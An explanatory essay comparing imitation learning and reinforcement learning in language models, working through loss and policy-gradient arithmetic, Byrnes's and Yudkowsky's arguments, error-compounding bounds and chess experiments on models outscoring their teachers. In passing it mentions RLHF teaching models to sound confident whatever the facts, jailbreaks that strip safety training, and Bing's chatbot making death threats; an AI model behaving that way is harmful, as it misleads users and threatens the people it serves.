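# Imitation learning and reinforcement learning as routes to human-level AI: how pretraining on human data differs from how people learn

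## Prediction, imitation and reward

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a machine to act. Imitation learning trains a system to produce the outputs that a demonstrator produced in the same situation. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a system more likely to repeat those of its own actions that were followed by higher reward. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained in both ways, starting with imitation of a very large body of mostly human-written text. Researchers disagree about whether this route can lead to human-level AI, meaning AI that can do, and learn to do, the intellectual work that people can. Much of the disagreement concerns a difference between how these models learn from what people write and how people learn from what others say.

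### How a predictor comes to speak

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until these probabilities fit the training text well. According to the University of New Mexico's teaching guide *How language models are trained* (2026), the leading models are pretrained on trillions of tokens.

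The loss measures how well the model fits the text. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so more surprising text has a higher loss. The loss of a passage is the sum of its tokens' losses, because the probability of the passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum (*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, 2026). The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the same sum, with the sign reversed, as the quantity that pretraining maximizes. On average, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies, so they can be read as forecasts.

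The model only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. Generating text takes a separate step, sampling, in which a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

A base model is one that has only been through pretraining, and its output resembles the text it was trained on. The University of New Mexico guide shows what the base version of Ministral-3-8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, produced when prompted for three causes of World War I. The model continued the prompt as if it appeared on a homework-help website, adding user names, account numbers and post times. Although this was a poor answer to the question, it was a reasonable prediction of what follows such a line on the internet.

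### One odd remark, with numbers

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The soup was too loud." Suppose also, for simplicity, that after "The soup was too" the model assigns probability to only three words: 0.60 to "hot", 0.39 to "salty" and 0.01 to "loud". The loss on "loud" is then 4.6.

The model derives its probabilities from a score for each word, and training moves the scores along the gradient, the direction in which the log-probability of "loud" rises fastest. The gradient for "loud" is 1 minus its probability, or 0.99. For each of the other two words, it is the negative of the word's probability, or −0.60 and −0.39. One step of size 1 raises the probability of "loud" from 0.01 to about 0.043, lowers that of "hot" from 0.60 to 0.53, and reduces the loss on "loud" to 3.1. Real training moves the probabilities in the same direction, but a single sentence usually changes them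 by far less because the steps are much smaller and all contexts share the weights being changed.

The new figure of 0.043 is a forecast that "loud" should follow these words in about four texts out of a hundred. It is also the rate at which a program will write "loud" here if it samples from the model without adjusting the temperature, so the program will now write it about four times in a hundred instead of once. The model has no separate number that could change this rate while leaving the forecast the same.

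### The two gradients side by side

RL has its own vocabulary for the same object. It calls the model a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation; the action here is a token or a whole answer. The simplest policy gradient works in three steps. The policy draws an action, the action receives a reward, and training moves the weights along the gradient of the action's log-probability, multiplied by the reward. With π for the policy, the two updates are:

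- Imitation: ∇ log π(token in the text, given the text so far)
- Policy gradient: reward × ∇ log π(token that the model drew, given the text so far)

If the model itself samples "loud" and the reward is 1, the scores change as they did in the example, and the probability rises to 0.043. A reward of 0 leaves the scores unchanged, and a reward of −1 lowers the probability to about 0.002. Imitation has no counterpart to these last two cases because it treats every word in the text as a success.

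One difference is that the text's author produces the tokens in imitation, while the model produces them in RL. In RL, a word with a probability of 0.01 is therefore evaluated only about once in a hundred draws. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes imitation as RL that is "off-policy", meaning that it learns from another agent's actions, and that gives every token a constant weight of 1.

The other difference is the weight given to each answer. Most RL methods subtract a baseline from the reward, so an answer gains probability only if it did better than usual. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, the baseline is the average reward of several answers to the same question. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, the correct answer then has a weight of 0.75 and each wrong answer a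 weight of −0.25, so the wrong answers become less likely. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats imitation as the case where the reward is always 1 and the baseline always 0, so the weight is always 1, however well the model already does on the example.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) writes the imitation gradient as an average over the model's own draws. A draw that matches the text gets a reward of 1, and any other draw gets 0. To recover the imitation gradient, each match must be weighted by 1 divided by its probability. The model draws "loud" once in a hundred times, so that match has a weight of 100. This is consistent with the constant weight, which applies when averaging over the text instead of the model's draws. Averaging over the model's draws shows more clearly that imitation, unlike ordinary RL, pulls the model strongly towards tokens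 it would hardly ever have produced.

Wu and colleagues cancelled this weight by multiplying the loss on each token by the model's probability for that token, which in the soup example would leave "loud" at about 0.01. They then trained small models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% on five mathematics benchmarks before this training, 18.0% after ordinary imitation and 31.6% after the modified version. The order was reversed on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, where ordinary imitation raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and the modified version lowered it to 30.1%. This reversal is to be expected from the formulas, because a rule that discounts tokens to which the model gives a low probability will keep out unfamiliar facts as well as strange remarks. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the sizes of these effects may not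 carry over to the largest systems.

### The stages of a current model

Developers apply these updates in a fairly standard order. Pretraining comes first, and its training signal at each position in the text is the next token.

Supervised fine-tuning follows pretraining and uses the same loss, but on a much smaller, selected set of prompts with good responses, and the model learns to predict only the response. Human annotators can write these responses, or a teacher model can generate them, as in *Distill Where You Fail*. A fine-tuned model tends to answer a question, whereas a base model might add further questions. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are the two main cases of imitation learning in language models.

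The third stage is RL from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that demonstrations are limited because qualities such as tone, politeness and harmlessness are hard to express as one correct response. So people compare several responses to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and RL then raises the probability of responses that the reward model scores highly. The signal is now a score for a whole response, and it estimates human approval. If raters prefer confident answers to hedged ones, the model will learn to sound more confident whether or not the facts support it.

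RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the estimate with an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program or the known answer to a mathematics problem. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that RLVR had become "the de facto new major stage" during 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate calculations without being programmed to. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) likewise describes a year dominated by reasoning models trained with RLVR and GRPO. The check applies only to the result, so the model produces the intermediate steps without an example to copy. But it samples those steps from a policy already shaped by imitation, and experiments are needed to determine how much each stage contributes to the finished model.

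RL can also use human data, so the distinction between imitation and RL is different from the distinction between learning with and without human data. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), for instance, the model learns through RL to predict the next segment of an ordinary document, and its reward depends on how its prediction compares with what the document's author wrote.

### Expecting and doing

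Predictive learning is learning to expect what will be observed, which does not in itself change how the learner acts. A chess player who studies an opponent may learn to expect a certain blunder in a certain position. This does not make her more likely to blunder the same way, and if anything it helps her exploit the mistake.

Such a learner has a predictor, which assigns probabilities to observations, and a separate policy, which assigns probabilities to her own actions. Predictive learning changes the predictor, and imitation learning changes the policy. Both can use the same loss, minus the log of the probability of the next token, so the loss alone doesn't show which kind of learning is happening. Pretraining becomes imitation learning when developers use the predictor as a policy by sampling from its output. Pretraining a network only to score documents for plausibility would be purely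 predictive learning.

The link between forecast and behaviour holds within a context, because a language model's probabilities depend on all the text that came before. If that text marks the speaker as a comedian or as someone with a fever, training can raise the probability of "loud" mostly for speakers of that kind. The model may then seldom produce the remark when it writes as a helpful assistant. So the claim that a pretrained model repeats what it has read needs the qualification "in similar contexts", and what it repeats can depend a good deal on which contexts the model treats as similar.

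Some writers object to the word imitation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model in pretraining has to predict human errors, which is a different task from making them. He compared it to an actress who knows someone well enough to play his mistakes on stage but need not be as prone to error as he is. Several readers replied that this describes the training task but leaves open what kind of thing the trained model is. One commenter cited the pseudonymous writer janus, who calls such a model a simulator because repeated sampling from its predictions plays out whole sequences of events. These positions conflict less than their labels suggest. Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a model trained on human text can be only as clever as the people who wrote it. The definition of imitation learning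 neither implies nor rules out that limit, because it specifies which outputs the training makes more likely but not the computation that produces them.

After RL, the probability a model assigns to a token is still its chance of producing that token, but it is a less reliable guide to what people write. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that models after RLHF were worse than their base models at predicting the next token of arbitrary documents. They suggest that RLHF concentrates probability on certain phrases that recur across responses and keep long answers coherent.

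In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the brain as learning by constantly predicting the next piece of sensory data, and calls this a "very close (not exact)" analogue of next-token prediction. This comparison of learning signals seems fair if the underlying theory of the brain is right. But it covers only the predictor and doesn't explain the policy, which chooses actions. Hearing a word and moving one's mouth to say it are different events, and something has to connect them.

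RL offers one candidate for that connection. In model-based RL, the learner also builds a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. It uses the model's predictions to compare possible actions by the reward they would bring, so prediction informs its behaviour without determining it. An actor-critic system has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. If an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the actor becomes more likely to choose it again, and if it turns out worse, less likely. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, expects future "brain-like AGI" to combine the two as a form of actor-critic, model-based RL. He uses the term for an AI that learns by the same kind of algorithm as the human brain.

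A person who hears someone say "the soup was too loud" will probably ask what they mean, whereas pretraining trains a language model to predict those words. Byrnes uses a similar example in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) and takes the contrast as a sign that language models learn in a fundamentally different way from people. The question is how deep that difference goes, and whether imitating enough human text, followed by RL, can still achieve what learning achieves in a brain. The answer affects how soon we should expect human-level AI, and from what kind of system.

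## The argument from the remark that a person does not repeat

The contrast between a person who asks and a model that repeats matters to both of the essays Byrnes published in June 2025. In *Foom & Doom 1*, it helps explain why he thinks a brain-like AGI would have to build up to human knowledge from scratch, while language models get that knowledge from text. In *Foom & Doom 2*, it helps explain why today's chatbots mostly behave decently and why he doesn't expect the same of brain-like AGI. Both conclusions depend on the same account of where a system's abilities come from.

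### The steps of the argument

Suppose an AI outputs a certain word, and the word forms part of a skilful plan that works. Random output would almost never do this, so there must be some reason why the AI produced that word and not another. For a current language model, Byrnes answers in *Foom & Doom 2* that the reason is "99%" that people would produce the word in similar circumstances. For brain-like AGI, he answers that it is 99% that the word belongs to a plan which the AI wants to carry out, and that this wanting goes back to its present and past rewards. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

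1. Pretraining turns an observation into a behaviour. If the next letter in the training text is "a", the model becomes likelier to output "a" in that context.
2. In a person, observing and acting use different signals. A listener's brain predicts incoming sounds, a speaker's brain sends commands to the mouth, and no straightforward translation leads from one to the other.
3. People do imitate each other, but only because they want to, and the wanting always comes in the end from reward.
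4. So a language model gets its abilities mainly from imitation, and a person gets them from reward.

Byrnes calls the first step "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior", because he thinks that people who work with language models have stopped noticing how odd it is. It works for text because the model's observations and its outputs are both tokens. In other kinds of data, observations and actions have different formats. Byrnes cites an example from Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt, who show a single frame from a film and ask what actions the people in it are performing. The frame records light but not the people's muscle commands. A network that learned to predict the next frame of a film could therefore draw people walking, but a robot could not use the drawing to move its legs.

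Byrnes finds a trace of the same thing in the word "hallucination", the usual name for a model's inventions, such as made-up book titles. Critics often say that "confabulation" would be more accurate, since a hallucination is a disorder of perception. Byrnes admits he doesn't know the term's history, but he thinks it suits a base model rather well because the model's output is something like its belief about what the incoming text looks like.

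For the third step he uses skateboarding. If someone you admire takes it up, you become more likely to try it, and if someone you despise takes it up, you become less likely to. A rule that turned observations directly into behaviour would push the same way in both cases. What a person sees can still affect what she does, by a longer route. In another of his examples, a man called Ahmed stands in a queue and after a few minutes gets ice cream. An onlooker learns that standing in the queue leads to ice cream, and she joins it if she already likes ice cream. (Byrnes adds that most people also have an innate drive to fit in, so for them the sight of Ahmed carries some motive of its own.)

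### Alice, Bob and the imitation module

The example of the puzzling remark appears twice. In section 1.7.1 of *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that if Alice says something he doesn't understand, he will notice and reply "huh?", and he usually won't start repeating her words in the same situation. He adds that if he did, he would gain no ability that language models don't already have to a greater degree, because what they do best is repeat what people said, with great sensitivity to context.

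Byrnes gives a fuller version of the argument in a reply to a critic under the same essay. In his example, Bob says X in context Y. Pretraining on that remark would make a language model more likely to say X in context Y, but Alice, an intelligent person, can hear it and ask Bob what on earth he is talking about.

Byrnes then imagines installing an imitation module in Alice's brain that makes her say X in context Y by reflex once she has heard Bob do so. He expects the module to hinder her learning and understanding. The reflex would replace her question, which is how she finds out what Bob meant. He contrasts the module with a "shoulder-Bob", the ability to tell herself what Bob would say in a given situation. A shoulder-Bob is useful to her, and Byrnes counts it as predictive learning.

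The thought experiment is persuasive about reflexes, but the harm comes from Byrnes giving the module control of Alice's mouth. A module that only suggested Bob's words, and let the rest of her brain accept or reject them, would be hard to tell from a shoulder-Bob. So the example counts against imitation that the rest of the learner cannot overrule. A base model fits this description, because sampling turns its predictions directly into output, but some other systems that include imitation may not.

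### Training on a remark and reading a remark

The example also conflates two claims about language models. One is that training a model on a remark makes the model more likely to produce it. The other is that a model repeats what is in its context, the text it is currently working on. This second kind of repetition, called in-context copying, does not change the weights, and a model could do either kind without the other.

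| | Alice | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the remark | She asks "huh?" | It continues a text that contains the remark, with its weights unchanged |
| As a lasting effect | She expects such remarks from Bob | If developers train it on the remark, it becomes likelier to produce it in similar contexts |

Byrnes compares Alice's immediate reply with the lasting effect of training on the model. A comparison along the top row would be with a finished chatbot's reply when a user types "The soup was too loud". The argument doesn't imply that the chatbot will repeat the remark. The remark is now part of its input, and its reply depends on what training has made likely after a puzzling sentence from a user, so it may well reply with a question. Experiments on copying can measure whether it repeats the remark.

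A comparison along the bottom row would test whether Alice herself becomes more likely to say X in the weeks after hearing it. Byrnes says she doesn't, unless something makes her want to. The "huh?" is weak evidence for this claim about human behaviour, because someone can be puzzled by a phrase on Monday and use it without meaning to on Friday.

### A model can learn who says what

One could reply that a good predictor would learn to give Bob's remark only when continuing Bob's text. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* comes close to this when it describes working out exactly who is talking as a hard inference problem and a large part of predicting text.

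Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Bob follows "The soup was too" with "loud" 30% of the time and everyone else does so 0.1% of the time. A well-trained model gives "loud" a probability of 0.30 if Bob's name precedes the line and 0.001 if Alice's does. If there is no name and the model gives a 2% probability that the speaker is Bob, the probability of "loud" is 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.007. Such a model has learned Bob's habit without applying it to Alice's lines.

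The training text may also contain Alice's answer. A model trained on the whole exchange becomes more likely to produce X in Bob's turn and "huh?" in Alice's. When developers later train it to speak as a helpful assistant, they can draw on its tendency to respond like Alice as easily as its tendency to talk like Bob. Byrnes's wording partly allows for this, because he says that a model outputs what people would output under *similar* circumstances, and he warns that models may not generalize as people do. His examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safety training, and the death threats made by Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

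This reply refutes the idea that a model simply repeats what it has read, but a subtler difference remains. Alice asks for clarification because she has noticed that she doesn't understand. After pretraining, a model produces "huh?" because a person in that position would probably be puzzled. The model might therefore ask even when it represents Bob's meaning well, or it might have no idea what he meant and carry on because people in such texts usually do. An experimenter could test this by checking whether a model's requests for clarification depend on its own ability to interpret a remark or on the likely reaction of a human reader. If later training makes them depend on the model's own ability, that part of the contrast with Alice will shrink.

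### Making some use of imitation

Byrnes was answering a critic whom others in the thread call Ryan. In his comments under *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan grants that human brains use less imitation than language models do, but he argues that developers can mix imitation with RL in nearly every approach to AI. He thinks that even brains would probably perform better if someone could modify their algorithm a little and add imitation training on the best data, using 10^26 arithmetic operations.

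Byrnes brought up the imitation module, and Ryan replied that he had something else in mind and that language models often don't work that way. He argued that because training on miscellaneous code repositories makes a model better in many other contexts, the model must be learning more than a reflex to write a certain line in a certain place. He thinks people do something similar with a much worse memory, and mostly without awareness, so "shoulder-Bob" doesn't describe it well either. He thinks people do learn by imitation, but he is happy for Byrnes to call it prediction, as long as Byrnes accepts that data from humans makes progress through the human range of ability more gradual. He wants to know whether developers can somehow use imitation data, and whether the brain's own algorithm could use such data as it stands seems irrelevant to him.

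This disagreement is partly about what "imitation" means. If it covers all learning from what other people say and do, then Alice imitates when she builds her shoulder-Bob, and Byrnes agrees that this helps her. Ryan's point about transfer is more substantial, but it is compatible with the first step of Byrnes's argument. An update that makes X more likely in context Y can also teach the model something general, because contexts share weights.

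Byrnes and Ryan do disagree about whether starting with imitation can ever help a learner. Byrnes expects any approach that includes imitation to do no better than language models, and probably worse. That claim goes well beyond what the Alice example supports, and his own analogy to Go is evidence against it. He compares language models to older Go programs, and the approach he expects to come next to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors. But the original AlphaGo started with imitation, as Ryan mentions in a footnote, and then surpassed the best human players through RL. Byrnes can answer that AlphaZero, a later program and the comparison he prefers, reached a higher level without any human games. The two programs suggest that imitation was useful in Go but eventually became unnecessary. Go is a special case, however, because its rules determine who has won, and much of what people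 want from an AI has no such check.

Another commenter on the essay questions a different inference. If imitation slows down near human level because human examples run out, the way people learn from one another might slow down at the same point for some of the same reasons, whether or not it is called imitation. If so, a brain-like AGI that learned from people would not avoid the problem merely by not imitating them.

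### Predicting people can be harder than being one

Byrnes gives imitation a "natural ceiling" at existing human knowledge. The best-known argument against such a ceiling is in Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, from April 2023, which predates Byrnes's essays by two years. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a page of number triples, each a product of two primes followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first, so it has to factor the number to predict what follows, which is far harder when the primes are large. Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't manage this for sizable primes. But he argues that the loss would keep falling if it could, so the training task doesn't limit the model to the writer's level.

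Ordinary text has the same property in milder forms. The results section of a scientific paper reports experimental outcomes that the researchers may not have been able to foresee. A person may spend an hour writing a rap verse that the model has to predict as it goes along. In the most extreme of Yudkowsky's examples, someone makes up the nonsense phrase "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Inventing the last word takes no effort, but a predictor would need to know the speaker extraordinarily well to give "mongo" a probability of 20% beforehand. Its loss on that word would be 1.6, compared with 11.5 for a guess spread evenly over 100,000 tokens.

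Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and several commenters objected to the comparison. One pointed out that a task's difficulty depends on how well it must be done. The brain also has a prediction task that nobody could do perfectly, such as forecasting the activity of every light-sensitive cell in the retina, and people manage by doing it moderately well. By the same reasoning, a model can predict text moderately well without surpassing anyone. A later reviewer thought that Yudkowsky had retreated in the comments to a more modest claim, which the reviewer accepts, that human-level ability is not enough to do the training task perfectly.

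The modest claim is enough to cast doubt on the ceiling, at least as an argument from the training task alone. It doesn't affect the contrast between Alice and the model, because even a model that predicts very well still outputs what it predicts. Any ability beyond the writers' own would also show only where the prompt makes the result of using it the likely continuation. A sufficiently strong predictor would write down the primes when given one of the large products, but it would continue a mediocre essay at the same mediocre level.

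### Learning that is neither imitation nor reward

Another objection is that imitation and reward are not the only ways to learn. People learn all day from things that surprise them. Someone who finds that a door opens outwards hasn't copied anyone, and it would be a stretch to say that she learned this from a reward.

Byrnes's own account already allows for this. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he describes a brain that constantly predicts sights and sounds and corrects its predictions when they fail. In the ice-cream example, the onlooker learns about queues through prediction, and only her liking for ice cream comes from reward. His dichotomy therefore concerns only the policy, which prediction alone doesn't change, so the objection is weaker there.

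But the fourth step of his argument is about abilities, and abilities depend heavily on knowledge. If Alice can repair an engine, reward may explain why she picks up the spanner, but much of her skill consists of accurate expectations about engines. It is more accurate to say that a person's abilities come from both prediction and reward. The contrast with language models then looks smaller, because pretraining also produces accurate expectations. The two still differ in how expectations lead to action and in what the expectations are about, since Alice has handled engines while the model was trained on what people write about them.

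### What would test each step

The first step of the argument holds for the exact context of a remark, because the gradient raises the remark's probability there. Experiments have to establish how far that increase spreads to other contexts. A researcher could train a model on odd remarks from one named speaker and count how often the model gives them to other speakers.

The second step is right that hearing and speaking use different nerves, but how easily the brain gets from one to the other is an open question. A person hears her own voice whenever she talks, so she has a lifetime of paired examples from which to learn which motor commands produce which sounds. If she has learned this mapping well, her brain can translate what she hears into speech, and she might need very little motivation to start imitating. Recordings of activity in the brain's speech areas while people only listen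 would be evidence on this question.

The claim that people imitate because they want to is harder to test, since *Foom & Doom 2* allows the motive to be unconscious and indirect. If people pick up an accent that brings them no visible benefit, a defender can always propose a hidden wish to fit in. To make the claim testable, researchers need to measure reward separately from the imitation it is supposed to explain. They could change the social reward for copying and see whether people copy more or less, or track dopamine, a brain chemical that many neuroscientists link to reward learning. If people copied just as much after the reward changed, that would be evidence against Byrnes's claim.

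To conclude where abilities come from, one has to compare stages of training. Byrnes supports his figure of 99% with numbers that he describes as partly made up. Before training, a model might produce the correct proof of a difficult theorem with a probability of 10^−50. After pretraining this might be 0.1%, after RLHF 1%, and after RLVR 30%. Measured in doublings of this probability, or bits, pretraining contributes about 156, RLHF 3.3 and RLVR 4.9, so pretraining's share is 95%.

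Pretraining's share depends heavily on the length of the answer. An untrained model that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would give a particular ten-token answer a probability of 10^−50. For a hundred-token answer, the probability would be 10^−500, and pretraining's share would rise to 99.5% even though the later stages contributed as much as before. Most of the doublings in probability presumably go towards producing grammatical text on the right subject. The calculation is good evidence that RL needs pretraining, because RL can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces, and an answer with a probability of 10^−50 would almost never appear. It is much weaker evidence about which stage turns a model that usually fails into one that often succeeds.

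Byrnes also argues that post-training changes the weights much less than pretraining does. RLHF uses far less computing power and often includes a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model, and he thinks RLVR uses most of its computing power to generate attempts and makes relatively few updates. He therefore sees post-training as favouring some pretrained patterns over others, though he says this might stop being true if RLVR grows enough. One commenter thought this view was already doubtful in 2025 and cited an interview from that May in which the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken rejected the idea that RL merely selects from what pretraining supplied.

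A chess experiment in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to both sides. On easy puzzles, RL amplified correct moves that the model already preferred after supervised fine-tuning. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent. The hard-puzzle result is still consistent with selection, but selecting moves that a model almost never makes can greatly change what it can do.

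### From a mechanism to a limit

It would be a mistake to read a limit on ability directly off the difference between Alice and the model.

 

AlphaGo and AlphaZero began their training in different ways, and both ended up stronger than any human player. Deriving a limit from Byrnes's mechanism therefore requires the further premise that some ability that matters for human-level AI cannot arise from matching human output, even with RL added afterwards. The remark about the soup doesn't supply that premise. Byrnes holds a view of this kind, but *Foom & Doom 1* states, and does not argue for, his belief that language models will never reach superintelligence.

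The example does suggest looking for such an ability in what happens after Alice says "huh?" Bob explains himself, and from then on she understands a phrase she didn't understand before. A chatbot can ask the same question and use the answer for the rest of the conversation. Its weights don't change, however, so the explanation is lost afterwards unless someone saves it and puts it back into the context, or trains the model on it. Continual learning means continuing to acquire knowledge and skills during use, through lasting changes to the learner. Alice does this whenever she asks a question and remembers the answer. An imitator would need either to learn how to do it from human text or to get the ability from another part of the system.

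## What an imitator can learn in principle

Engineers studied the limits of imitation well before chatbots existed, because they wanted robots and cars to learn from human operators. They can now predict fairly well how an imitator will perform compared with the people it copies. It is much less clear whether an imitator can also copy those people's ability to learn. That debate is based on an argument Byrnes made in 2026, some small experiments and a good deal of intuition.

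### How small errors grow

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a learner to copy recordings of an expert. Pretraining is behaviour cloning on text. The method's weakness is that the recordings cover only situations the expert encountered. After a mistake, the learner may face a situation the expert never did, where its training is a poor guide, and so make more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

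Suppose a learner departs from the expert's action with probability e, averaged over the situations the expert meets, and the penalty for a bad step is at most 1. Over T steps, the learner's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most e × T². With e = 0.001 and T = 100, this limit is 10. If each mistake were penalized only on the step where it happened, the limit would be e × T, or 0.1.

The bound of 10 is the worst case, in which all the errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a 10% chance of an error on that step, and a learner that never recovers then loses all 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly, such a learner loses about half the run on average when it goes wrong, and the expected excess is about 4.9. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a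 similar example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts a sequence using its own earlier predictions as input. His formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes for the same e and T.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert says what he would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the engineer adds these answers to the training data for the next round. The bound becomes u × e × T, where e now measures errors in the learner's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The remedy therefore works only where a competent person could recover. If the expert can recover almost at once, u is about 1 and the bound is 0.1. If a single slip is fatal, as on a cliff road, u can be as large as T, which returns the bound to 10.

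A base model writing a long answer is in the same position as the cloned driver. If it writes one wrong line in a proof, the text becomes one that competent authors seldom write, and a likely continuation is another mistake. But human writing also contains recoveries, such as "wait, that can't be right", and a model can learn from them what to do after a mistake. RL helps in a different way, by training the model on its own outputs. Like DAgger, it provides feedback in the situations the model actually gets into, though the feedback is a score rather than an expert's correction.

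### When imitation escapes the penalty

The T² bound assumes a given error rate per step. In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra studied how many demonstrations a learner needs when it trains with the log loss used in pretraining. This loss adds up over a whole run, so a learner that fits the demonstrations well has a small chance of departing from the expert anywhere in the run. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, this chance is at most a constant times ln(N)/n, a bound that doesn't include the length of the run. Here n is the number of demonstrated runs and N is the number of candidate policies the learner chooses from.

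With a million candidates (N) and a thousand demonstrations (n), ln(N)/n is 13.8/1000, or about 0.014. In a task that either succeeds or fails, where the penalty for a whole run is at most 1, the excess penalty is of that order whether the run has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can add a penalty of 1, the excess for a 100-step run is about 1.4. This excess grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, rather than to T².

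This result depends on several conditions. The guarantee is fully independent of length only if the total cost of a run stays bounded. The set of candidate policies must not grow with T, as it would if the learner used a separate policy for every step, and it must include one that matches the expert. For experts who vary their behaviour, as human writers do, the guarantee improves more slowly with the number of demonstrations.

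For language models, the matching condition is the one I doubt, if only because writers know things they don't write down.

 

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that cannot match the expert, like someone who falls when copying a more skilled tightrope walker. It proves that such a learner does better if it practises in a wider set of situations than the expert's own, but this requires attempting the task as well as having recordings of the expert.

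### Beating the players it copies

The bounds so far measure how far an imitator falls short of its expert, but an imitator that copies many experts can outperform all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this happens.

Suppose three experts answer questions with ten possible answers each. Each expert knows a different third of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, so each scores 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.1, or 40%. A model that fits all their answers perfectly learns the average of their answer probabilities. On any question, it gives the right answer a probability of (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 40%, and each wrong answer about 6.7%. If it samples from these probabilities unchanged, it also scores 40%. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model sampled this way can never outscore the best expert, because its score is the average of the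 experts' scores.

At a temperature near zero, the program always picks the most probable answer, which amounts to taking a vote among the experts. Here that answer is right on every question, so the score rises to 100%. At the same setting, the model in the soup example would almost never write "loud".

Voting removes only errors that the voters don't share. If two of the three experts hold the same misconception, a model sampled at a low temperature repeats it every time and does worse on that question than the expert who knew the right answer.

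Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human chess games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only the moves and result of each game, without the rules or a picture of the board. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The 1500 model did not surpass the players in its training data.

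Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the 1000 model, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average and by more than 5 in some positions. The model chose the best available move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play sensibly and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player. The researchers suggest that the 1500 model failed because better players vary less in their moves, so voting corrects less. They found less variety in the stronger players' games, but could measure it only in positions that occur often, which leaves out most of the middle game.

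The theory also assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, but people on the internet mostly write about what they know. A model trained on a nurse's posts about wounds and a mechanic's posts about brakes could outdo each of them across both subjects without any voting. The paper allows for such an effect but leaves its analysis to later work.

An imitator can therefore be broader and more reliable than any of the people it learned from. That may be most of what matters for much ordinary intellectual work. But a vote can only pick an answer that some voters already give, and Zhang and colleagues stress that they found no evidence of solutions a human expert could not have devised. To go further, a system has to find things out, so copying people's ability to learn becomes more important than copying their answers.

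### Byrnes's case against copying a learner

In 2026 Byrnes argued that a system cannot learn by imitation how to learn continually. His example starts from a deep Q-network, an RL system that estimates how much reward will follow each possible move in a video game. After each move, it compares its estimate with the reward it received plus its estimate for the new position, and it changes its weights to reduce the difference. It starts with random weights and plays terribly, but after many updates it plays well.

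Byrnes imagines training a transformer to predict each next move of a deep Q-network as the Q-network learns the game Breakout over a million steps. The experimenter then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play by repeatedly outputting the most likely move. The transformer might well play as the Q-network did at some stage of its training, but it would be harder for the transformer to keep improving as the Q-network would have.

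Byrnes thinks people confuse two learning algorithms. One trained the transformer and has stopped. The other, which the transformer is supposed to imitate, learns by changing the weights of a deep Q-network. The transformer's own weights no longer change, so everything the network would have stored in its weights over millions of updates has to fit into the transformer's activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its context. Even at ten tokens a step, a million steps would fill a context of ten million tokens, and the transformer would somehow have to work out from them what the network had learned.

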